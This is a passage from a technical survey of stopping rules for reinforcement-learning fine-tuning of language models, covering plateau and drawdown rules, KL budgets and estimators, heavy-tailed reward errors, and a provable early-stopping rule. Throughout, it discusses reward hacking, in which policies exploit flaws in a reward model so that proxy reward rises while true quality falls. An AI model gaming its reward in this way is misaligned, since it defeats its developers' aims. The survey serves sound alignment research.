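where r_t is the expected reward at step t, k is the length of the window and δ is a small tolerance.

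The length of the window strongly affects when the rule stops the run. Suppose the reward approaches its ceiling exponentially with a time constant of 100 steps, and δ is 0.05. With a window of 50 steps, the rule stops the run around step 264, after 93 percent of the eventual gain. With a window of 10 steps, it stops the run around step 113, after 68 percent. The rule can also miss a collapse in reward. If the reward falls below its starting value, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so their ratio is positive and the run may continue.

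A drawdown rule stops training after the reward falls. *KINESYS* (Frahm, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system for adding visual effects such as smoke or snow to photographs. For each editing request, the system fine-tunes an image generator for up to 100 steps, using feedback from two judge models. It uses the scores from one of them, EditReward, to decide when to stop. At each step, it averages EditReward's scores over three candidate images, then averages that value over the last ten steps. It can't stop the run before step 50. After that, it stops when the smoothed score has been more than 0.3 below its highest value so far for three steps in a row, and it restores the best saved state.

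The rule reacts faster to larger falls. If the score suddenly drops by 1.0 from a steady peak, the ten-step average falls by 0.1 per step and passes the limit on the fourth step, and the run ends on the sixth. After a sudden drop of 0.5, the run ends on the ninth step. A lasting drop of 0.3 or less never triggers the rule. That is a large tolerance, because the finished system outscored the best competing open-weight editor by only 0.34 on the same scale.

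The minimum of 50 steps keeps the rule from ending a run too early because it began badly, and restoring a saved state undoes the damage done before the run stops. Frahm and colleagues then choose among all the saved states by scoring an image that each one generates from random noise not used in training. Their ablations vary the judges, the number of candidates and the number of runs, but not the stopping rule, so its contribution is unknown.

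A drawdown rule stops training when the reward falls, which means that optimization has failed to increase it, for instance because an update was too large. The rule is a useful guard against instability but offers little protection against a flawed reward model, because the proxy reward keeps rising as the policy overoptimizes. A plateau rule also offers little protection whenever gold reward peaks before the proxy levels off.

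### Forecasting the plateau

If reward curves always have the same shape, a developer could fit the curve early and predict where it will flatten. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a single dataset of mathematics problems. To save memory they stored the models at reduced precision and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). In every run, the reward rose slowly for the first tenth of training, steeply for the next tenth and very little afterwards. They fitted

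R(t) = 1.009 r₀ + 2.5 s + 0.401 / (1 + exp(−39.875 (t − 0.1))),

where t runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training, r₀ is the initial reward and s is the model's size in billions of parameters.

Only the last term changes during training, and it completes about 98 percent of its rise by t = 0.2. The formula is much less convincing as a forecast of the reward's level. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the size term alone contributes 20 points before any training. The larger Llama model levelled off at about 20.8, and under the formula, training can add only 0.4.

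The recommended stopping point is also unclear. Nimmaturi and colleagues say in their abstract that training beyond about 80 percent of an epoch (one pass over the data) brings negligible gains, but they later recommend stopping at 20 to 30 percent. *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, which used the same four models, recommends stopping at 70 to 80 percent of an epoch, although its curves flatten at about 20 percent. The larger figure may have been confused with the share of the total reward gain that came before the plateau, which was also 70 to 80 percent in that paper. That share would mean that 20 to 30 percent of the gain came after the curve had supposedly flattened, which is not negligible.

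Nimmaturi and colleagues also propose a power law, under which the remaining distance to the maximum reward at step N is proportional to N^(−0.3). Halving that distance then takes about ten times as many steps. Under this law, reward keeps rising slowly for as long as training continues, whereas the S-shaped curve implies that most of the run adds little reward. Both curves may fit the early part of a run.

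Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, replaced these fitted curves with a derivation. They treat the gap e between the current expected reward and its plateau as the position of a weight on a spring:

M e″ + C e′ + K e = noise.

The mass M, friction C and stiffness K depend on training settings such as the learning rate and on one measured quantity. When friction dominates, the gap closes exponentially, as in the group's earlier work. Keeping the mass term adds the slow start that a pure exponential lacks. The model also predicts when training becomes unstable:

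K η n > 1 − μ,

where η is the learning rate, μ is the optimizer's momentum and n is the number of steps between refreshes of the policy copy that generates the training outputs. With μ = 0.9 and Kη = 0.01, for example, waiting more than ten steps between refreshes would destabilize the run.

The resulting curve fitted the training rewards of three models with an R² of at least 0.91. The researchers tested the instability prediction only on a small artificial problem, because their language-model runs were too heavily damped to show it. The main limitation for a stopping decision is the assumption that expected reward alone describes the policy, which makes two policies with equal reward identical even if their quality is very different. The researchers add four diagnostics because reward hacking, unstable training, a policy that concentrates on too few outputs, and groups of outputs with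 nearly equal rewards can all look alike on a reward curve.

The best-tested forecast uses a different signal. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and measured the policy's pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computing time spent so far, R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point at which half the gain has arrived, and B controls the steepness. Using ScaleRL, their own training recipe, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the next 50,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely. A larger model's curve, fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours, also held up to 45,000.

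A forecast of this kind estimates how much compute further progress would take, but the developer still has to decide when to stop. In an invented example, the initial pass rate is 30 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is then 54 percent after 20,000 GPU-hours, 56.7 percent after 40,000 and 58.2 percent after 80,000. The first doubling adds 2.7 points for 20,000 more GPU-hours, and the second adds 1.6 points for 40,000 more. Whether either gain is worth the compute depends on the budget and on what else the GPUs could do.

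### Longer training on verifiable rewards

These long runs are hard to reconcile with the advice to stop within a single epoch. The 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL run lasted 7,400 steps. At the study's standard 48 problems per step, that would be almost seven passes over the 52,000 training problems. Khatri and colleagues report that it was 3.5 times as long as the run in ProRL, an earlier study of prolonged reinforcement learning, which implies that ProRL ran for about 2,100 steps.

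DeepSeek also trained well past one epoch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from rule-based checks of its answers for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 epochs. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Stopping at 80 percent of the first epoch would have ended the run halfway, at step 5,200. Performance jumped markedly later, at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

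The jump followed a change of settings, so it is weak evidence that waiting longer is enough by itself. It does suggest that a plateau can come from the training setup, even when the model has more to learn. Khatri and colleagues found, for example, that small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them had been limiting the policy. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau rule would have stopped training at the lower ceiling, even though the model could still improve.

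*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes two other ways a long run can stall. In one run, scores on held-out programming problems from the competition site Codeforces dropped sharply. In others, progress levelled off while KL suddenly rose. The researchers responded with a "hard reset", in which they made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, cleared the optimizer's state and resumed training. This restored stability and allowed further improvement. A developer whose stopping rule has been met can therefore try a reset before ending the run, although KL from the new reference no longer measures distance from the starting model.

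Studies disagree about how long to train partly because their experiments differ in scale. The early plateaus come from small models with few trainable weights, trained on one GPU and a single dataset. Epochs are also a poor unit of training length, because a plateau at step 500 falls at half an epoch on one dataset and a quarter of an epoch on another twice the size. Where the evidence conflicts, the long runs deserve more weight because they measured later gains directly, on held-out problems or competition questions.

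None of this supports long training against a preference reward model. With a verifiable reward, a higher pass rate on unseen problems is usually close to what the developer wants, so the main drawback of continuing is the extra computing time.

### Fixed step budgets

The simplest rule sets the number of steps in advance. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta observe that many large training pipelines run for a fixed budget or number of epochs, often without a principled reason for the length. One advantage of a step count over the reward is that the policy can't influence it, so the run ends on schedule however badly the policy exploits the reward model.

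DeepSeek used a budget in this way for DeepSeek-R1. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. It scored reasoning tasks with rules rather than learned reward models. For general requests it used a safety model and a separate helpfulness model, the latter trained on 66,000 comparisons in which another DeepSeek model had picked the better answer. DeepSeek balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to reduce the bias toward long ones, but still found that more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking".

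Their evidence is a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This fits their explanation that the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model. But Codeforces tests programming, and the helpfulness model was trained on other kinds of requests, so the policy might have become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at programming. Either explanation would be a good reason to keep the phase short, but neither shows that 400 steps is the right length.

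A budget that works in one setup may fail in another. For example, the larger policies trained by Raychev and colleagues peaked earlier. Papers also count steps differently. Each of DeepSeek's steps covered 512 outputs, whereas the 128,000 steps in a run by Moskovitz and colleagues amounted to only 100 rounds of collecting data and updating the policy. The learning rate matters too, because larger updates can move the policy further from the starting model in the same number of steps.

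## Stopping at a set distance from the starting model

A KL budget is a stopping rule based on the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The developer chooses a limit, ends the run when KL passes it, and keeps the last checkpoint below it. Tracking KL adds almost no computation to a run that already compares the two models. Unlike a preference score, KL has a natural zero and a fixed unit. The developer has to choose the limit using other evidence, usually from an earlier run in which people or a gold reward model judged checkpoints at several distances from the starting model.

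### Estimating KL from samples

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible output, so training programs estimate KL from outputs that the policy generates. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the starting model divided by its probability under the policy. The simplest estimate adds up the log-ratios over the tokens of an output:

k₁ = Σ ( −log ρ )

Averaged over outputs, k₁ is unbiased but noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the estimate can even be negative, which true KL never is. A common alternative adds a correction that averages zero:

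k₃ = Σ ( ρ − 1 − log ρ )

Suppose the next token must be A or B. The policy gives each 50 percent, while the starting model gave A 25 percent and B 75 percent. Then k₁ is 0.69 for A and −0.41 for B, while k₃ is 0.19 for A and 0.09 for B. Both average 0.14, the true KL, and k₃ varies much less in this example. But k₃ can be very noisy when a token that was common under the starting model has become rare under the policy, because ρ is then huge. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position. Their estimate is unbiased and never noisier than k₁. Using it in the penalty made RLHF more stable and more often produced policies with the best available trade-off between reward and KL.

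Noise in the KL estimate matters most when the KL limit is small. If the log-ratio of an output is normally distributed, its variance is twice the KL. With 512 outputs, the standard error is 0.2 nats at a KL of 10 nats, or 2 percent. At a KL of 0.02 nats, the standard error is 0.009 nats, almost half the KL.

The outputs must come from the policy being measured. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, k₃ no longer estimates KL when the tokens come from another source, such as an older copy of the policy. Developers also need to know whether their program sums the per-token KL estimates or averages them, because an average of 0.05 nats per token is a total of 10 nats for a 200-token answer.

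### How KL grows

If KL grows with the square of the step count, as it roughly did in the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues, a run that reaches 5 nats at step 1,000 will reach 20 at step 2,000 and 45 at step 3,000. With a limit of 30 nats, the developer can expect to stop near step 2,450. If the program saves a checkpoint only every 500 steps, the last one within the limit will be from step 2,000, at only 20 nats, so it helps to save more often as the run goes on.

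How quickly a policy moves away from the starting model depends on the setup. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes, and the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps. They also note that PPO restrains each update, which makes KL from the starting model grow much more slowly. For reasons they could not identify, this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

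KL does not always keep growing during training. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert shows a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, a verifiable reward and no penalty. Over about a million outputs, KL rose and then fluctuated. A KL budget might never stop such a run, so the run also needs a step limit.

To derive the best-of-n formula, rank all the starting model's outputs by score and let u be the position of the chosen one, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL between the two is

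∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score, and that otherwise it is generally an upper bound. The gap can be large. If the starting model has only ten equally likely answers to a prompt, the KL from always giving the best one is log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the formula with the exact KL in cases like this and proposes an estimator to replace it.

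### Holding KL at a target

A developer can also let the run continue at the limit. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 with a KL penalty whose coefficient β a controller adjusted after every batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 e)

When KL is above its target, the controller raises β, the weight of the KL penalty, and the stronger penalty pulls the policy back toward the starting model. It lowers β when KL is below the target. For example, if KL is 9 nats and the target is 6, the error is 50 percent. The controller caps the error at 20 percent and raises β by a tenth of that, or 2 percent, per update. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double. The controller doesn't end the run, and Ziegler and colleagues set the run's length separately, at 2 million outputs.

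Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances from the starting model. Reward tends to rise with KL, so a run at 12 nats may outscore a run at 6 nats even if its method is no better. Holding both runs at the same KL removes that advantage. For example, when they compared reward models trained on different numbers of simulated labels, they set a target of 8 nats for every run. For the policies that people judged, the targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing.

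A fixed β also leads to different KL in models of different sizes, so *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller with a KL target of 0.15. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, β had a median of 0.13 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76.

Adaptive controllers can also fail. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall halfway through a PPO run with adaptive control because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without control reached a higher reward, but at a much higher KL. Lambert notes that developers have since mostly returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

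### Whether a penalty does the same as stopping early

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, with the policy and reward model both fixed at 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping early. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a theoretical work with no experiments of its own, also holds that penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

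Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a reason to treat the two differently. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, so the run has to stop before it gets there. A penalty changes the optimum to

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The penalized objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), and the first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is highest when π and π* are identical, so there is exactly one optimum, and in principle the run can continue until it converges.

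Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β at 0.5, the optimal model gives B 45 percent of the time and is 0.41 nats from the starting model. With β at 0.1, it gives B more than 99.9 percent of the time.

However, this optimum need not be at the peak of gold reward. The developer sets the distance by choosing β, but the distance a given β produces depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers little guidance on such settings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that human ratings of InstructGPT were poor with β at 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The coefficient therefore matters, but the comparison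 didn't vary the length of the run, so it doesn't show that a penalty works better than stopping early.

The theory and the experiment are compatible. Among all policies at a given KL, one of the form π* has the highest average proxy reward, so a penalized run should earn more proxy reward than an unpenalized run at the same KL. Gao and colleagues observed this, but the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. Real runs may also end well before convergence. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one of their tasks and found that their policies were still well short of it after 2 million outputs, although longer training closed most of the gap.

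The practical advantage of a penalty is that KL levels off, so stopping late does less harm. Whether it levels off where the theory predicts depends on the code. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four ways of adding the penalty while training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

| Estimate and where the program adds it | Expected gradient | Result in training |
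|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | correct | stable, best scores |
| k₁ in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| k₃ in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| k₃ in the loss (usual in GRPO) | wrong | stable, lower scores |

With k₁ in the loss, the program differentiates the log-probability of each sampled output. These gradients average to zero because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so the k₁ term adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β. With k₃ in the loss, training is stable but optimizes a different objective, so it shouldn't be expected to converge to π*. Both formulas are still valid for measuring KL on fresh outputs, so a developer can enforce a KL limit even if the penalty is faulty.

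### What a budget guarantees

KL limits how far the average of a score can move. Mroueh gives the bound

| average score under π − average score under π₀ | ≤ σ √(2 · KL).

The bound applies to any score that is sub-Gaussian under the starting model, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, a score X with mean m must satisfy log E[exp(λ(X − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. The score can be the proxy reward, the gold reward or the share of answers that pass a safety test. The bound limits losses as well as gains.

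No training algorithm can exceed the bound. For normally distributed scores, the optimum π* reaches it exactly, with a gain of σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). The developer can use the bound to check the training log. If σ is 1 and KL is 8 nats, the proxy reward can have risen by at most 4. A larger gain means that the KL estimate is wrong or extreme scores are more common than assumed.

For a pass rate between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so the bound becomes √(KL/2). With a KL budget of 0.02 nats, the pass rate can change by at most 10 percentage points, and with 0.5 nats, by at most 50. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, the largest change possible for any pass rate, so it no longer limits the change.

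Budgets in preference training are usually larger than that. Suppose the starting model fails a safety test on 1 percent of its answers. A policy that produced only those failing answers, in the same relative proportions, would have a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the starting model. It would fail every time and still be within the 6-nat budget that Ziegler and colleagues used for descriptive writing.

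Even a tiny budget limits only the average KL over all prompts. If one prompt in a thousand asks about drug doses, and the policy's rate of harmful answers rises from 1 percent to 100 percent on those prompts alone, the average KL rises by less than 0.005 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at low KL. Other changes can increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

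The right KL limit also depends on the algorithm. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain because each update builds on the last, so a limit that suits best-of-n would stop a PPO run much too early. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

A budget of several nats is therefore based on experience with similar runs rather than a guarantee, and a new reward model or algorithm requires a new measurement.

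### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The bound fails when the proxy reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach any average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the reward model overrates an output by more than t points with probability 1/t². One output in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points, and the average error among those outputs is 2,000. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time gains about 20 points of proxy reward at a KL of only 0.08 nats. A policy that produces outputs overrated by more than 10,000 points only 0.1 percent of the time gains the same amount at 0.01 nats. In both cases the other outputs are as good as before, so gold reward barely changes. With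 normally distributed scores and σ = 1, a gain of 20 would require 200 nats.

A cap on KL may not help. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how large that error is. Larger errors are rarer under the starting model, so exploiting them takes more KL. To stay within the cap, the policy must exploit errors less often or give up some of its improvement in ordinary answers. Once errors supply most of the reward, the policy loses less reward by giving up the improvement. They think gold reward would probably end up close to its starting value, but they did not observe this in training.

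Their tests of two open reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have required a distance of 13 nats from the starting model and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

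Kwa and colleagues also proved that gold reward can rise without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality, which a KL penalty may not correct. Heavy tails are easier to guard against. The developer can clip scores to a fixed range, and pass-or-fail rewards already have one. Clipping loses information when extreme values are real, as with the profits of a trading program.

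### Recipes without a KL penalty

Several recent training recipes have dropped the penalty. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) gives the example of DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement learning method. Lambert lists others from 2026. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own group tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

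These recipes limit the distance between the policy that generated the training outputs and the policy that learns from them, rather than the distance from the starting model. The two policies diverge when generation runs in parallel with training, or when the two processes use software with slightly different arithmetic. Long tasks make this worse. TMax training was stable when the agent took fewer than five turns and became less stable beyond ten. PPO usually limits the divergence by clipping each token's probability ratio. GLM-5 and Kimi instead ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range. DPPO, a related method, chooses which tokens to ignore by directly estimating how far the two distributions differ.

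The case against the penalty isn't settled even for verifiable rewards. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using outputs from out-of-date copies of the policy. Runs without a penalty were unstable, but a small penalty (β = 0.005) kept training stable when they added k₁ to the reward or k₃ to the loss.

The newer recipes are weak evidence that a developer can ignore KL when training against a preference reward model. Lambert attributes the shrinking role of the penalty partly to verifiable rewards, which are much less prone to overoptimization. Like PPO's limit on single updates, the newer limits don't cap the total distance from the starting model. A developer who wants a KL budget in such a run has to keep a copy of the starting model and compute its log-probabilities on fresh outputs at each checkpoint. That measurement also helps predict how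 much the policy will forget.

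## Stopping at the last point where improvement is guaranteed

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, named for the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule. Its one assumption is a limit on how far the proxy reward can differ from the true reward (their term for gold reward). They proved that if this limit is correct, no step before the stopping point can lower the true reward, even though the developer never measures it during training.

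### Training as a climb inside a polytope

The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action a in each situation s:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the policy is in s and takes a at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. A reward function R assigns a number to each of the same pairs. The policy's expected reward is the dot product η · R: multiply each frequency by its reward and add up the results. For a chatbot that answers once, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so the occupancy measure is simply the probability of each answer to each prompt.

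For a single prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, and all possible policies together form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. With more prompts or longer tasks, the triangle becomes a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and no dents. Training moves the policy through this shape toward higher reward, and Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to roughly follow the path along which reward rises fastest.

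Suppose the proxy reward is 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, while the true reward is 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. The steepest path on the proxy reward has two straight stretches:

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Path meets the edge | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

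At first, the policy mostly shifts probability away from C, which has the lowest proxy and true rewards, so both rewards rise. The path has to turn when the probability of C reaches zero. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if probability moves from B to A, which lowers the true reward.

A turn doesn't always cause a drop in the true reward. If A were the better answer, the true reward would have kept rising. The true reward drops only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy reward and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, these angles are 38° and 19°.

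The proxy reward gained per unit of distance also never increases along the path. If a later stretch gained more than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would be steeper than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, that line lies inside it, so the steepest path would have run along it instead.

### The stopping rule

To compare two rewards, the method first removes the part of each that can't affect how policies rank. For a chatbot that answers once, this means subtracting the average score over all possible answers to each prompt. This also removes the arbitrary constants in a preference reward model's scores. The angle between the two resulting rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

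Suppose the developer knows that this angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the step from policy i to policy i + 1 could lower the true reward exactly when

(proxy gain from the step) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖,

where R̂ is the projected proxy reward and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The rule is to stop before the first such step and keep policy i.

The formula follows from the angle α between the step and the proxy reward. The proxy gain per unit of distance is ‖R̂‖ cos α. In the worst case, the angle between the step and the true reward is α + θ. The step then lowers the true reward if α + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos α being less than sin θ.

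Let θ be 30° and let both projected rewards have length 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the first three steps gain 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45 of proxy reward per unit of distance:

| Step | Proxy gain per unit | α | Worst possible true gain | Best possible true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 26° | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 46° | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 63° | −0.06 | 0.84 |

The third step falls below the threshold, so the developer keeps the policy reached after the second, which is the last one on the path for which the developer can rule out a drop in true reward. Stopping there may give up a gain much larger than the loss it avoids, because the third step might have lowered the true reward by 0.06 per unit of distance or raised it by 0.84.

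This is the rule as stated in Corollary 1 of the paper. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so a program that copied it would stop before the first step in this example and return the starting policy. The error remains in the conference version, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024).

### The cost in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated environments small enough to solve by direct calculation: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares (some with a cliff along one side), random networks of up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, made one the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to produce ten proxies. They computed the policy at 27 levels of optimization pressure, which stood in for the successive steps of a training run.

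The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points. This figure depends on the mix of proxies, because proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks, so it is not an estimate of how often a preference reward model causes overoptimization.

With the stopping rule, the true reward never dropped. But the researchers had constructed both rewards, so they could give the rule the correct angle, and stopping early still gave up a lot of true reward:

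| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover two ways of increasing the optimization pressure. Results also varied widely within each environment. In a quarter of the cliff runs, early stopping lost more than 71 percent of the true reward, while in one run on a grid with a penalty-free path it gained 62 percent. On average the rule lost reward because the true reward never fell in roughly 81 percent of cases, and stopping early could not help in those. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop matters more than performance.

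### When the assumed angle is wrong

If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the policy ends up as bad as one trained without the rule. In the three-step example, suppose the developer assumes 30° but the real angle is 50°. The rule would still allow the second step, even though that step could lower the true reward by 0.10 per unit of distance. Setting θ too high is safe but stops the run sooner. At 50° the threshold is 0.77, so the developer would keep the policy from the first step.

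Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. For a preference reward model, how often it agrees with the true reward on comparisons gives a rough estimate of θ. If proxy and true scores are jointly normal, the two rewards rank a random pair of answers the same way with probability 1 − θ/180°, so an angle of 30° corresponds to 83 percent agreement.

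The agreement rates that Dai and colleagues measured convert to a θ of 43° for answers that the reward model's training data supported and 75° for unsupported ones. A developer who estimated θ from supported answers would therefore set it much too low for the unsupported ones that optimization tends to produce. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model's low training error doesn't guarantee that a policy optimized against it will perform close to the best achievable, even with the penalties used in RLHF.

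A reader raised the same difficulty in the comments on the researchers' summary for the AI Alignment Forum, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The reader argued that proxies fail because they break down entirely in new conditions, rather than because they are slightly inaccurate everywhere. One example was a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes. The theorem covers such failures if θ accounts for them, but to know that it does, the developer would need to know how the proxy behaves on outputs that nobody has checked.

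The developer can also use the rule to decide when to collect more information instead of ending the run. Training pauses at the threshold, the developer obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller θ, and training continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that each new θ is a valid limit and that the limits shrink to zero. They report no experiment of this method, and human comparisons are unlikely to reduce the error to zero.

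### Why the rule does not transfer directly to language models

A language model can compute the probability of any one answer, but the rule needs the lengths of vectors that have an entry for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. That is too many to score, and a sample from the policy covers only a tiny fraction of them.

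Even a perfect calculation would be useless, because the length of the proxy reward counts every possible answer equally, and nearly all of them are gibberish. With θ at 30°, a step that moves probability only among readable answers can pass the test only if those answers account for at least a quarter of the squared length. So few answers are readable that the rule would stop almost any run before its first step, unless the reward model gave nearly all gibberish the same score.

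Occupancy measures are harder to calculate for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The situations these agents reach depend on their surroundings as well as their own choices, so the measures can't be calculated from the policy's probabilities alone. The developer would have to estimate them from many complete runs, which Karwowski and colleagues say could be resource-intensive and noisy.

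Another comment on the forum post was that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through the polytope. A run that stops at the first failing step still avoids a drop, whatever path it took, because the theorem compares any two policies. An irregular path can only make the run stop at a worse point than necessary.

### Guarantees relative to the starting model

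Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid the gibberish problem by weighting each output by its probability under the starting model. The angle then becomes a correlation between proxy and true reward across the starting model's outputs. If cos θ stands for that correlation, their bound is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − sin θ · √χ²) / cos θ, with χ² = E[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − 1.

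Both gains are measured from the starting model, in standard deviations of its scores, and the average is over the policy's outputs. The bound is positive when the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds sin θ. This condition closely resembles the one in the earlier rule but guarantees less. A positive bound means that the policy is better than the starting model, but the latest steps may still have made it worse.

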